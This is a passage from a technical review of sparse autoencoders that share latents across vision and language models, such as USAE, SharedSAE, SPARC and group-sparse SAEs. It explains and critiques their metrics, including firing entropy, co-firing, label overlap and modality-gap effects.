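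All six cross-model $R^2$ values are positive, which Thasarathan and colleagues take as evidence of shared features. The values are evidence that each code carries information about the other models' activations. They probably underestimate how much, because the dictionaries were never trained on the other models' codes and should do better if they were. But $R^2$ only measures prediction, so different concepts that usually occur together would also raise it.

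Thasarathan and colleagues also applied the USAE, without further training, to datasets of textures and celebrity faces. For DINOv2, $R^2$ fell from 0.77 to 0.69 on textures and 0.75 on faces. For ViT, it fell from 0.59 to about 0.45 on both. A latent that responded to animals' lower jaws in ImageNet also responded to human jaws in the face photographs. These results make it less likely that the latents depend on peculiarities of ImageNet, although some things that appear together, such as dogs and leashes, would do so in any collection of photographs.

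### Firing entropy and co-firing

A latent "fires" in a model on a given patch if its activation in that model's code exceeds a threshold. Firing entropy measures how evenly a latent's firings are spread over the models. If $p^{(i)}_k$ is model $i$'s share of all the firings of latent $k$, then

$$FE_k = -\frac{1}{\log M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p^{(i)}_k \log p^{(i)}_k$$

With three models, a latent that fires equally often in each has shares of 1/3, and its entropy is log 3 / log 3 = 1. If it fires equally often in two models and never in the third, the entropy is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. If it fires in only one model, the entropy is 0.

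Because firing entropy compares only totals, it can't show whether the models respond to the same patches. For this, Thasarathan and colleagues count co-fires, the patches on which a latent fires in all the models at once. The co-fire proportion for a model is the number of co-fires divided by the latent's total firings in that model. Four invented latents show how the two measures differ:

| Latent | Fires in SigLIP | Fires in DINOv2 | Fires in ViT | Co-fires | Firing entropy | Co-fire proportion (SigLIP, DINOv2, ViT) |
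|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0, undefined |
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.58 | 1, 0.125, 1 |

Latent 2 might respond to dogs in SigLIP, wheels in DINOv2 and sky in ViT. Its entropy would still be 1, because each model activates it on 100 patches.

In the real USAE, over 1,000 of the 6,144 latents had the maximum entropy, and a second group had an entropy of around 0.6. Few were below 0.2. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the first group is universal and that the second favours two of the three models. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the entropy alone, because a latent like number 4, which fires mostly in one model, has nearly the same entropy as one that two models share equally. The first conclusion is also weaker than it seems, because TopK allows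 every encoder the same number of active latents per patch. This keeps the total number of firings similar across models, so some latents would have balanced totals by chance. Randomly renumbering one model's latents and recalculating the entropies would show how many do.

The co-fire proportions are better evidence. Over the 1,000 latents that contribute most to reconstruction, they averaged 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for ViT. One or two hundred of these latents had proportions above 0.5, up to about 0.8. If a latent fired independently on 1% of patches in each model, its expected proportion would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If it fired on half of all patches, the expected proportion would be 0.25. The encoders therefore agree far more often than chance would predict, at least for latents that fire rarely. But on average, when an important latent fires in one model, it fails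 to fire in at least one of the others about two thirds of the time, so the models often use the same latent differently.

Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's lower average means that SigLIP and ViT share more concepts with each other. The measure can't show this, because it counts only patches where a latent fires for all three models. Each latent therefore has the same number of co-fires in every model, and its proportions differ only because it fires more often in some models than in others. The reconstruction results suggest the opposite, since SigLIP and ViT rebuild each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.28, compared with 0.34 for SigLIP and DINOv2 and 0.38 for ViT and DINOv2. This ordering stays the same if we divide each value by the $R^2$ that the rebuilt model gets from its own code. Counting co-fires for each pair of models would be a more direct test.

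### Are universal latents more important?

The paper's most striking claim is that the most important concepts are also the most universal. It measures importance by energy, the squared length of a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{Energy}(k) = \|\mathbb{E}_x[Z_k(x)]\, D_k\|_2^2$$

The correlation between a latent's energy and how often it co-fires was 0.63 over all latents and 0.89 over those with at least 1,000 co-fires.

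Much of this correlation may come from how energy and co-firing are defined. A latent's average activation is the fraction of patches on which it fires, multiplied by its average strength when it does. Energy therefore grows with the square of the firing rate, and the number of co-fires grows with the firing rate too. Suppose two latents both have a strength of 2 when they fire and co-fire on 30% of their firings, but the first fires on 1% of patches and the second on 10%. With directions of length one, their energies are (0.01 × 2)² = 0.0004 and (0.1 × 2)² = 0.04. The second latent has 100 times the energy and ten times as many co-fires, but it is no more universal than the first. Such latents would produce a strong correlation between energy and co-firing without any link between importance and universality. Correlating energy with the co-fire proportion, among latents that fire equally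 often, would avoid this.

Another likely cause is the training objective, which favors latents that help rebuild all the models. Training tends to use shared latents for each model's most important concepts, and would do so even if those concepts were no more likely than others to appear in all three models.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) report a measurement that depends less on how often a latent fires. They trained a USAE on four language models with about a billion parameters each, then took each encoder's 128 most active latents for the same piece of text. On average, 49.5 of the 128 were the same for all four encoders. Rebuilding each model from only those latents explained 61% of the variance, against 73% for all 128. The remaining latents, though more numerous, explained only 27% on their own.

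On each input, the agreed latents are therefore more important for reconstruction. This too is partly expected, because a strongly active latent stays among the top 128 even if the encoders differ slightly, while a weak one easily drops out. The same number of each model's own strongest latents explained 66%, slightly more than the agreed latents did. So universality here doesn't predict a latent's importance any better than its strength already does.

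### Drawing the same latent in each model

Thasarathan and colleagues first looked at the patches that activate each latent most. Among the 100 latents with the highest energy, they found latents for colours, thin wiry objects, bolts of both metal and rubber, dog faces without the eyes, and the faces of animals in a group. They chose these examples by hand and acknowledge that a small percentage of latents were uninterpretable.

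Top examples can hide differences between models because they are all natural photographs, in which many things occur together. Coordinated activation maximization looks for differences by creating a separate image for each model. Starting from an artificial image, it repeatedly changes the image so that the chosen latent becomes more active in that model's code:

$$x^{(i)}_\star = \arg\max_x \; Z^{(i)}_k(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

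$R$ penalises unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The latent index $k$ is the same for all the models, so the resulting images can be compared side by side.

For latents such as "crosses", "keypads" and "objects from above", the method produced recognisable images in all three models. But patterns such as curves were much larger in DINOv2's images than in the other two models', and DINOv2 also responded more strongly to large curves in real photographs. For a latent that highlighted brown grass in photographs, some of the models' images also contained birds. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that animals also influence the latent.

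The bird example resembles the one with dogs and leashes. The photographs alone suggested a single grass concept, but the generated images suggest that at least one model may represent something closer to "animal on grass". Comparing generated images is a useful way to find false sharing, but it doesn't measure how common false sharing is, because a person has to judge the images one latent at a time. The generated images also show only what activates a latent most, so they could look similar for two models that respond differently to ordinary images.

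### Latents that only one model uses

Latents with low firing entropy fire almost only in one model. Thasarathan and colleagues found many such latents for DINOv2 that respond to perspective and depth. Two respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point. Others respond to scenes seen at an angle, uphill slopes in the background, the corners and top faces of box-shaped objects, and the rims of domes. The researchers attribute these latents to DINOv2's two training tasks, matching views of an image and predicting hidden patches, which should both be easier for a model that represents the geometry of a scene.

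In SigLIP, the exclusive latents often linked an object with printed text. Thasarathan and colleagues describe one latent that responds both to star shapes and to the word "star" in a photograph, and another that responds to musical instruments and to written music notes. This fits SigLIP's training on captions, although the text here is part of the image, and the USAE never received activations from SigLIP's text encoder.

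These latents are probably good evidence that the models' activations differ, because they formed even though the objective discourages them. They are weaker evidence that the other models lack the concept. ViT might represent converging lines at a different latent index, or with too little variance to be included in its code. Training a classifier to detect vanishing points from ViT's activations could test this. The small number of exclusive latents is even less informative, since the objective would keep it small in any case.

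### Later versions

The original experiment used only the final layers of image encoders. Thasarathan and colleagues found that training became more sensitive to its settings as they added models. Later work has tried to make the models share more than latent numbers, and has applied the idea to other kinds of models.

Zhu and Luo object that a USAE aligns only the indices of the latents, since latent 512 still has a different direction in each model. Their method uses a single shared dictionary. A fixed random matrix for each model first converts that model's activations to a common size, and one encoder computes the codes for all the models. For each latent, a learned gate divides the activation between the shared dictionary and a private dictionary for that model. An extra loss term is lower when the models activate the same latents on the same patch. On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared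 dictionary alone reached an average $R^2$ of 0.54, and adding the private ones raised it to 0.60.

This seems to show that one set of concept directions can describe all three models, but the models must use the shared dictionary differently. The random matrices make the three models' vectors for the same patch nearly perpendicular. Zhu and Luo found that searching for the same image across models in this space worked barely better than chance. If all the models had the same code, the shared dictionary would return the same vector for each. No single vector can be close to three perpendicular targets, and the best compromise has an average $R^2$ of 1/3. Reaching 0.54 therefore requires the codes to differ considerably between models, so some of the "shared" directions must mainly serve one model. The codes still have something in common, because searching with the shared reconstructions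 worked up to a hundred times better than chance, though success rates were low.

Language models need a different kind of pairing because they split text into tokens differently. Ognev and colleagues cut the text into windows that end at the same place for all four of their models and compare the activations at the end of each window. Their method, SharedSAE, keeps the USAE's requirement that one model's code rebuild the others, but gives all the models the same set of active latents during training. Half of the time this set is based on all the models together, and half of the time on one randomly picked model. After training, a model's active latents can be selected without the other models.

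They also trained without the cross-model reconstruction loss. Each model's reconstruction of its own activations stayed almost the same, at about 94% of what a separate SAE achieved. But the variance that one model's code explained in another fell from 60% to 4%, and the typical correlation between a latent's activations in two models fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Codes that can reconstruct other models' activations therefore describe each model about as well as codes that can't, and the loss selects the ones that can. The common information must already be in the activations, since no loss could make one model's activations predict another's if they were unrelated. The correlation of 0.70 isn't evidence that the models agree spontaneously, because they still had to use the same active latents during training.

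*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) aligns the models outside the dictionary. It uses a pair of adapters for each language model to convert activations into a common space and back, then trains one ordinary SAE on the converted activations of four models. The SAE left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained in these models and 11% in OLMo, a fifth model it was not trained on. Its loss has no term for sharing, so if two models activate the same latents, the cause must be the adapters or the models themselves.

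A USAE can also include a text encoder. *SPARC* trained a USAE on CLIP's image and text encoders and DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, using features from the Open Images dataset. The training procedure is the same, but captions have no patches, so it can't match the models location by location as in the vision experiment. The text encoder's code also has to rebuild everything the image encoders represent, including details missing from the caption.

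## Forcing image and text encoders to activate the same latents

A USAE selects latents separately for each encoder, so two encoders can activate different ones for the same photograph. For each input, SPARC selects one set of latents for all encoders, which can differ only in how strongly they activate them. The main experiment in *SPARC* joins DINOv2 (which the paper calls DINO) with the image and text encoders of CLIP. CLIP's text encoder had already been trained with images, although not with DINOv2.

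### One selection for all encoders

Each encoder $s$ computes a score $h^s_i$ for every latent $i$. The selection rule, global TopK, adds up the scores from all the encoders and picks the K latents with the largest sums. Each encoder then keeps its own scores for these latents and sets any negative ones to zero:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_s h^s\Big), \qquad z^s_i = \begin{cases}\max(0,\, h^s_i) & \text{if } i \in I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

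For example, suppose DINOv2 receives a photograph of a dog on grass with a small ball, and the text encoder receives the caption "a dog with a ball". With four latents and K = 2, the codes might be:

| | Dog | Grass | Ball | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's scores | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Text encoder's scores | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| DINOv2's code, separate selection | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
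| Text code, separate selection | 1.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| DINOv2's code, global selection | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Text code, global selection | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

When latents are selected separately for each encoder, the two codes share only the dog latent. Global selection activates the dog and grass latents in both codes. The text code loses the ball from the caption and gains a little grass, which the caption doesn't mention.

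The active latents can still differ slightly. If DINOv2's score for grass were 1.8 and the text encoder's were −0.2, the sum of 1.6 would exceed the ball's 1.5, but the text code would have a zero for grass. Encoders with generally larger scores also have more influence on the sums.

The rule fixes which latents are active but not what their strengths mean, so SPARC adds a cross-reconstruction loss:

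$$L = \sum_s E\big(x^s, D_s(z^s)\big) + \lambda \sum_{s \neq t} E\big(x^t, D_t(z^s)\big)$$

Here $x^s$ is the activation vector of encoder $s$, $D_s$ is its decoder, and $E$ is a normalised squared error. The first sum covers each encoder's reconstruction of itself, and the second covers every reconstruction of one encoder from another's code. A USAE also reconstructs across models, but from one encoder per step. SPARC uses all the encoders and decoders at every step, so each decoder learns to reconstruct from the other encoders' codes. The computation grows with the square of the number of encoders, but training on three of them took less than 25 minutes on one GPU once their activations had been stored.

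SPARC was trained on 1.7 million captioned photographs from the Open Images dataset, with 8,192 latents and K = 64. Each encoder produces one activation vector per photograph or caption, so the codes describe whole images, not patches.

### The label overlap of 0.80

Counting the active latents that two codes have in common would be pointless here, because the rule makes the overlap nearly complete. The headline result of *SPARC*, a Jaccard similarity of 0.80, measures something else. For each latent and encoder, the researchers took the 50 test images with the highest activations and counted their Open Images labels. For two encoders $s$ and $t$, with counts $n^s_c$ and $n^t_c$ for label $c$, they then divided the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones:

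$$J(s, t) = \sum_c \min(n^s_c,\, n^t_c) \;\Big/\; \sum_c \max(n^s_c,\, n^t_c)$$

Suppose a latent's top images in DINOv2 include 40 labeled "dog" and 20 labeled "grass", and its top images in the text encoder include 30 of each. The smaller counts for each label add up to 50 and the larger counts to 70, so the similarity is 50/70, or about 0.71.

The researchers also trained versions without the global rule, without the cross-reconstruction loss and without either, and they retrained a USAE on the same data. The table adds two search tests, in which a code from one encoder had to find its partner among the other encoder's codes:

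| Selection | Cross-reconstruction | Latents alive in all three encoders | Label overlap | CLIP image finds DINOv2 partner | CLIP image finds its caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Yes | 84.4% | 0.80 | 35.2% | 3.4% |
| Global | No | 98.2% | 0.73 | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Separate | Yes | 43.6% | 0.26 | 36.6% | 1.1% |
| Separate | No | 85.7% | 0.17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| USAE | Yes | 45.3% | 0.22 | – | – |

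A latent is alive in an encoder if it ever activates there. With separate selection and no cross-reconstruction, nothing links the encoders, so 0.17 is roughly the overlap between unrelated latents. Some labels are common everywhere, which keeps this overlap above zero.

The labels played no part in training, but the selection rule can still produce this overlap when the encoders don't agree, because it limits which images can be among the top 50. Suppose the rule selects a latent on 1,000 test images (about the average for a living latent), nearly all of dogs, and one encoder's scores for this latent are small random positive numbers. That encoder's top 50 would be a random sample of those images, so its label counts would closely match the other encoders', even though its scores contain no information about dogs.

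This objection applies only if the evaluation also used global selection. It probably did, because the same share of latents, 15.6%, was dead in each of the three encoders, which would be a surprising coincidence if each encoder had selected its latents independently. The ablation also supports the objection, since global selection produced an overlap of 0.73 without any loss term linking the encoders, and adding cross-reconstruction raised it only to 0.80.

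The comparison with the USAE is also flawed, because the average covers all 8,192 latents, including dead ones. If dead latents count as zero, as the wide spread of SPARC's values suggests, SPARC's live latents average about 0.95, and the USAE's average about 0.38 over the pairs of encoders in which they are alive. Dead latents would then explain part of the USAE's low score, but not most of the gap.

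The retrained USAE's code also explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 77% in the original experiment by Thasarathan and colleagues. This might be due to a difference in scale between the encoders, since SPARC normalises each encoder's error and the USAE loss doesn't. Whatever the cause, 0.22 is probably not the best a USAE can do on these encoders.

Every latent in the full version was either alive in all three encoders or dead in all three. *SPARC* presents this as a success, because any live latent can then be compared across the encoders. It also means the method finds no exclusive latents, whatever differences exist between the encoders. Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE in which some latents for perspective and depth were almost exclusive to DINOv2, and captions rarely describe either.

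### Searching with one encoder at a time

The search tests are better evidence because each encoder probably selected its latents independently. If a paired image and caption had been given the same 64 latents out of 8,192, retrieving one from the other should have been easy, but recall was often only a few percent. The researchers also searched with captions they wrote themselves, which had no paired image that could influence the selection.

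Cross-reconstruction matters more than the global rule for finding the same image in another vision model, the reverse of the result for label overlap. With cross-reconstruction, separate selection did slightly better than global selection (36.6% against 35.2%), even though its label overlap was only a third as high. Label overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two encoders produce similar codes when latents are selected separately for each.

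The rule seems to help match images with text. On Open Images, it raised recall from 1.1% to 3.4% when retrieving captions with CLIP's image codes, and from 0.9% to 2.1% with DINOv2's. CLIP's original vectors reached 9.8% on the first task, so the sparse codes lost about two thirds of that recall even with the rule.

A version trained and tested on MS COCO, a smaller dataset with short captions, did much better. Searching with DINOv2's code returned the right caption first in 34.7% of cases, compared with 30.1% with separate selection. DINOv2 was not trained on text, and there were thousands of captions to choose from, so its activations must contain much of the information that captions express. But the search compares whole codes, so it can succeed when many latents roughly agree, even if some of them stand for different concepts in the two encoders.

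A further test used individual latents. For each of 432 Open Images labels, the researchers looked for the latent whose activity best predicted whether an image had the label. They measured the error as cross-entropy, which is 0.693 for guessing:

| Version | CLIP image | CLIP text | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global selection, cross-reconstruction | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.541 |
| Separate selection, no cross-reconstruction | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 |
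| USAE | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.649 |

Linking the encoders made single latents slightly worse at detecting labels in the two image encoders and clearly worse in the text encoder. If all three encoders already represented the same concepts, linking them should do little harm. The result suggests that the shared latents are partly a compromise that hurts the text encoder most, though the drop may instead come from training being harder with more constraints. Reconstruction shows the same pattern. The text encoder's own code explained 87% of its variance with separate selection and cross-reconstruction, but only 73% with global selection.

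In ablations on dictionary size, adding latents worsened reconstruction across encoders when each encoder selected its latents separately, but improved it under global selection. A larger dictionary offers more ways to represent the same concept, so encoders that select separately have more chances to select different latents. Over a range of settings, global selection usually reduced cross-reconstruction error by two to three times as much as it increased self-reconstruction error.

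### Finding objects in an image from text

Because the image and text codes use the same latents, the researchers could use text to locate objects in images encoded by DINOv2. They multiplied DINOv2's code for an image by the text encoder's code for a phrase, latent by latent, and summed the products. They then traced which parts of the image contributed most to this sum. They could also trace a single latent, such as latent 279, which highlighted a cat in the image and the word "cat" in the caption.

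They tested the method on the object outlines in MS COCO, which the Open Images version had never used, with the class name as the phrase. The score is the mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. DINOv2 with SPARC scored 0.143, compared with 0.129 for separate selection and 0.100 for the USAE. CLIP's own image-text similarity scored 0.157. DINOv2 therefore came close to CLIP without any language training, and the global rule contributed little to that result.

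However, the heatmaps often depended more on the image than on the phrase. For a bedroom, "wall", "lamps" and "pillows" all gave nearly the same heatmap, centred on the bed, while CLIP's heatmap moved to the right place for each phrase. With "grass", SPARC highlighted the dog standing on it. A method that always highlighted the most prominent object could do fairly well on this benchmark, especially since the evaluation left out small objects. Repeating the evaluation with the wrong class names would show how much of the score depends on the text.

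### Text encoders that had learned only from text

In an additional experiment, *SPARC* joined ten encoders. Three of them, E5, GTE and Qwen, were trained only on text, like the RoBERTa model that Dhimoila and colleagues paired with DINOv2. Codes from these three explained 13% to 14% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 12% to 13% for the text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP, which were also trained on images.

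CLIP and SigLIP should have done better if experience with images made text codes compatible with DINOv2. The result therefore seems to favour the convergence reading, but if all ten encoders helped select the latents during this test, the selection passed information about the image into the "text" codes. The $R^2$ values are also hard to interpret. In the USAE trained for comparison, every code explained about 79% of E5's variance, including codes from image encoders that had never processed a caption. Such uniform values suggest that the decoder returned almost the same vector for every input, yet by the paper's formula a constant output can't score above zero. Repeating the test with each text encoder selecting latents alone would remove at least the first doubt.

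### Aligning latents through the loss

Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, use a shared sparse space to connect DINOv2 to Vicuna, a language model that had not learned from images. They aim to let Vicuna describe pictures and answer questions about them without changing either model's weights. They mention an earlier method, VL-SAE, as a study of image and text concepts in such a space.

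The SPARE component computes the codes by converting the activations of DINOv2 and Vicuna to a common size and passing both through one shared encoder. Each model then has its own decoder. Instead of using TopK, SPARE multiplies each latent's activation by a gate between 0 and 1, and loss terms push most gates towards zero. With this design, the encoder can still use different latents for an image and its caption, and Shen and colleagues note that sharing coordinates doesn't guarantee that each one means the same thing for images and text.

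A second component, BEAM, is meant to provide this common meaning. A small nonlinear network first rewrites DINOv2's code into a new representation, called Bridge, which the common encoder then encodes again. BEAM aligns this second code with the code of the caption on two levels. At the sample level, the code for each image should be closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. At the neuron level, each latent should respond to matching images and captions in the same way. BEAM averages the latent's scores over the patches of each image and the words of each caption. Over a batch of pairs, it then computes the correlation $C_{kj}$ between latent $k$'s scores on the images and latent $j$'s scores on the captions. Two of the loss terms are proportional to

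$$\sum_k (1 - C_{kk})^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k \neq j} C_{kj}^2$$

The first term promotes consistent activation of each latent across the two modalities, and the second penalizes its correlation with other latents. A contrastive term also rewards matching response patterns.

This loss directly optimizes concept consistency, so agreement between the latents afterwards would mainly show that training worked. It also compares scores before the gates, so the active latents can still differ. The loss aligns Vicuna with Bridge, not with DINOv2's original code. If a latent responds to dogs in both Bridge and Vicuna, the nonlinear network may have assembled that concept from several others in DINOv2.

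The main results measure captions and answers, not whether individual latents agree. On MS COCO, the complete system scored 0.562 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, against 0.511 for the best of the existing connectors that Shen and colleagues retrained on the same data. Removing the shared sparse encoder lowered the score to 0.538, while removing the final component, which combines DINOv2's original code with Bridge, lowered it to 0.501. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from parts of the system other than the shared dictionary.

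With the final component removed, Shen and colleagues also tried simpler mappings in place of the nonlinear network. A geometric mapping scored 0.397 and a linear one 0.322, against 0.501 for the nonlinear network. This could mean that DINOv2 and Vicuna organise their concepts differently, so that turning one space to fit the other isn't enough. But if the geometric mapping is a rotation, as in the baseline they compare with, a linear mapping could reproduce it exactly and should have scored at least as high, so the scores must also reflect how well each mapping trained.

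The conversion also loses visual information. Accuracy fell from 66.6% with DINOv2's original code to 59.8% with Bridge on object recognition, and from 76.1% to 65.5% on spatial relations. This is why the final component returns to the original code. The part of DINOv2's representation that aligns with captions leaves out details that DINOv2 represents, including some that Vicuna needs to answer questions about the image.

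## One dictionary for images and texts in a joint embedding space

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space, so a single ordinary SAE can process both. Although CLIP's training places photographs of dogs near captions about dogs, the two often activate different dog latents, which is called a modality split.

### The modality gap

Training brings an image closer to its own caption than to other captions, but the image vectors as a group remain apart from the text vectors. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured it in six dual encoders in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. In the smaller of their two CLIP models, whose vectors all have length one, the average image vector was 0.72 away from the average caption vector. The model still found the right partner among 256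 candidates 97% of the time.

Both are possible because a search only ranks the candidates. Suppose the joint space has one axis for "dog" and one for the modality. A photograph of a dog has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and its caption has (0.8, −0.6), so their inner product is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If every other caption also has −0.6 on the modality axis, that axis lowers every caption's inner product with the photograph by the same 0.36, so the ranking stays the same.

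### Why the latents divide

The gap can lead an SAE to store a concept twice. With K = 1 in this example, an SAE can store (0.8, 0.6) for dogs in photographs and (0.8, −0.6) for dogs in captions, and rebuild both vectors perfectly. A shared latent with the direction (1, 0) would leave an error of 0.6 in each, unless K were 2 and another latent could supply the modality component. Splitting the concept therefore lowers the reconstruction loss when few latents can be active and the dictionary has room for both copies. Subtracting the SAE's learned offset doesn't close the gap, because the offset is the same for images and captions.

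Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, suggest that some latents are active in only one modality partly because only the top K latents are kept. For example, if a latent scores up to 0.50 on captions and up to 0.45 on images, but needs 0.47 to be among the top K, it will be active only on captions, although its direction barely distinguishes the two. The researchers tested this by using each latent's direction to classify vectors as images or captions. For many latents active in only one modality, especially in CLIP, the accuracy was close to chance.

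### Linking separate latents with a bridge score

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on four vision-language models, including CLIP and SigLIP. They gave each latent a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on texts. A latent that averages 0.03 on images and 0.01 on texts has a score of 0.75. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, and nearly all of the latents that contribute most to reconstruction activated mainly on one modality.

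These important latents were also stable across training runs. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, 512 accounted for 99% of the total activation. Matched latents from two runs had an average similarity of 0.92 among those 512, but only 0.16 over the whole dictionary. The split is therefore unlikely to be caused by the random starting weights.

To find out which image latents correspond to which text latents, they defined a bridge score for each pair of latents $i$ and $j$:

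$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{image}\, z_j^{text}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is the average product of the two activations over matching images and captions, and the second is the inner product of the latents' directions. Suppose the two dog latents from the example are both active at strength 1 on 2% of pairs. Since the inner product of their directions is 0.28, their bridge score is 0.02 × 0.28 = 0.0056. If a text latent for leashes is active at strength 1 on half of these pairs, and the inner product of its direction and the dog image latent's is 0.05, the bridge score for those two latents is only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

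The second factor makes the score less likely than co-activation alone to link things that merely occur together, since their directions can be unrelated. This works only in a joint space, where the angle between an image latent and a text latent is meaningful. The bridge score matches latents post hoc, so no loss in the dictionary's training pushed the linked latents to correspond, although CLIP's own training did. The scores depend on how often a concept occurs, and the links are often many-to-many, between clusters of related latents.

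### Making joint activation cheaper

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, try to prevent the split during training. Their SAE encodes an image vector $x$ and its caption's vector $y$ separately, as the codes $z$ and $w$, and adds a group-sparse loss to the two reconstruction errors:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

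This applies the joint norm from crosscoders to activations instead of decoder norms. If an image and its caption activate different latents at strength 1, the norms sum to 2, but if both activate the same latent at that strength, the sum is about 1.41.

The two strengths don't have to be equal. As in a crosscoder, the saving doesn't depend on meaning, so merging different concepts that usually occur together can lower the loss.

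The full method also uses cross-modal masking. Before TopK, it randomly removes latents with a probability of 0.2, using the same mask for an image and its caption. TopK then selects latents for both codes from the same remaining set, so latents that are rarely selected can be selected and trained.

Kaushik and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents and K = 32 on CLIP, and on CLAP, a dual encoder for audio and text, using captioned music. They then tested zero-shot classification, comparing the sparse code of each input with those of the class names:

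| Accuracy | Standard SAE | Group-sparse loss | With masking | Original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 65.7% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CLAP, music genres | 37.6% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| CLAP, instruments | 26.5% | 30.3% | 35.4% | 33.9% |

Two codes that share no active latents have a similarity of zero, so these accuracies depend on how much the image and text codes overlap. The group-sparse loss clearly increased useful overlap, even on datasets the SAEs were not trained on. The standard SAE still reached 30% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so its split was far from complete.

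Some of the improvement may come from the offsets rather than the loss. The group-sparse SAE learns separate offsets for images and texts, which can remove the constant part of the modality gap, while the standard SAE, as the paper defines it, has only one offset. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

With K = 64, the standard SAE's ImageNet accuracy fell from 35.7% to 30.4% as the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 8,192 latents. Kaushik and colleagues consider the effect of size minimal, but the drop would be expected if a larger dictionary leaves more room for separate copies. SPARC's ablations showed a similar pattern when each encoder selected its latents separately.

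They also counted the latents that were active at least once in each modality. On the dual encoder SigLIP2, the number active in both rose from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288, but accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 45.1% to 48.1%. The count is a weak measure of sharing, because a latent that responds to a thousand images and one caption counts as active in both. Their multimodal monosemanticity score has a similar weakness. It uses a separate encoder to measure the similarity between the images and texts that activate a latent, then takes a weighted average. Because the weights always add up to 1, a latent that responds to only one caption could still get a high score.

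This split can make the dictionary harder to interpret. Kaushik and colleagues named each latent after the word or phrase with the CLIP vector closest to its direction, then listed the latents that contributed most to a classifier for blonde hair. In the group-sparse dictionary, most of these latents had names such as "blonde woman", while in the standard one, the names also included "cactus" and "heron". A latent used only for images may have no good match among text vectors, so its nearest word can be misleading.

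### Whether a split dictionary can always be improved

Kaushik and colleagues also prove a theorem about split dictionaries. They assume $n$ pairs of vectors, where the inner product of each pair exceeds some positive number $c$, and a completely split dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly with at most K active latents and no negative activations. They prove that a dictionary with $n$ additional entries can rebuild the same vectors with at most K + 1 active latents, such that the two codes of every pair have a positive inner product.

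The proof works through one image-caption pair at a time. Since the image and caption vectors have a positive inner product, at least one image latent and one caption latent must have directions with a positive inner product. The proof keeps the image latent, subtracts from the caption latent's direction its component along the image latent's direction, and adds the remainder to the dictionary as a new entry. The image latent and this new entry can then be used to rebuild the caption.

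In the dog example, the directions are (0.8, 0.6) for the image latent and (0.8, −0.6) for the text latent. Subtracting 0.28 times the image direction from the text direction leaves (0.576, −0.768), which becomes (0.6, −0.8) when rescaled to length one. The caption's embedding is still (0.8, −0.6), but it is now written as 0.28 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.96 × (0.6, −0.8). The caption's code and the photograph's code now both use the image latent, so their inner product is 0.28 instead of zero.

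Both codes now use the old image latent, but its direction still points partly towards the image side of the modality axis, so it is hardly a shared dog concept. The new entry has to cancel that image part and therefore represents a difference between two latents instead of a concept.

Another problem is that the proof adds one dictionary entry per pair, so a million pairs would add a million entries to the original 8,192. Pairs that use the same two latents could share an entry, because the entry depends only on those latents. But the proof doesn't use this fact, so the theorem gives no limit based on the number of concepts. The guaranteed inner product can also be tiny. If K = 32 and all active latents are equally strong, it is only $c/1024$, or about 0.0003 for $c = 0.28$.

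Kaushik and colleagues take the theorem as a sign that the split comes partly from how SAEs are trained. Their experiments are stronger evidence for this than the theorem, because they increased the overlap without enlarging the dictionary.

### Equal energy in images and texts

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from a criterion for what makes a latent shared. Their Iso-Energy assumption is that a concept common to images and texts has the same energy in both, where energy means the average squared activation:

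$$\mathbb{E}_{images}[z_k^2] = \mathbb{E}_{texts}[z_k^2]$$

A latent can represent the same concept in images and texts without having equal energy in both. If the sky is visible in 30% of photographs but mentioned in only 3% of captions, even a perfectly consistent sky latent would have about ten times as much energy in images. Equal energy also doesn't show that a concept is shared because, as with firing entropy, the latent may respond to different things in images and texts.

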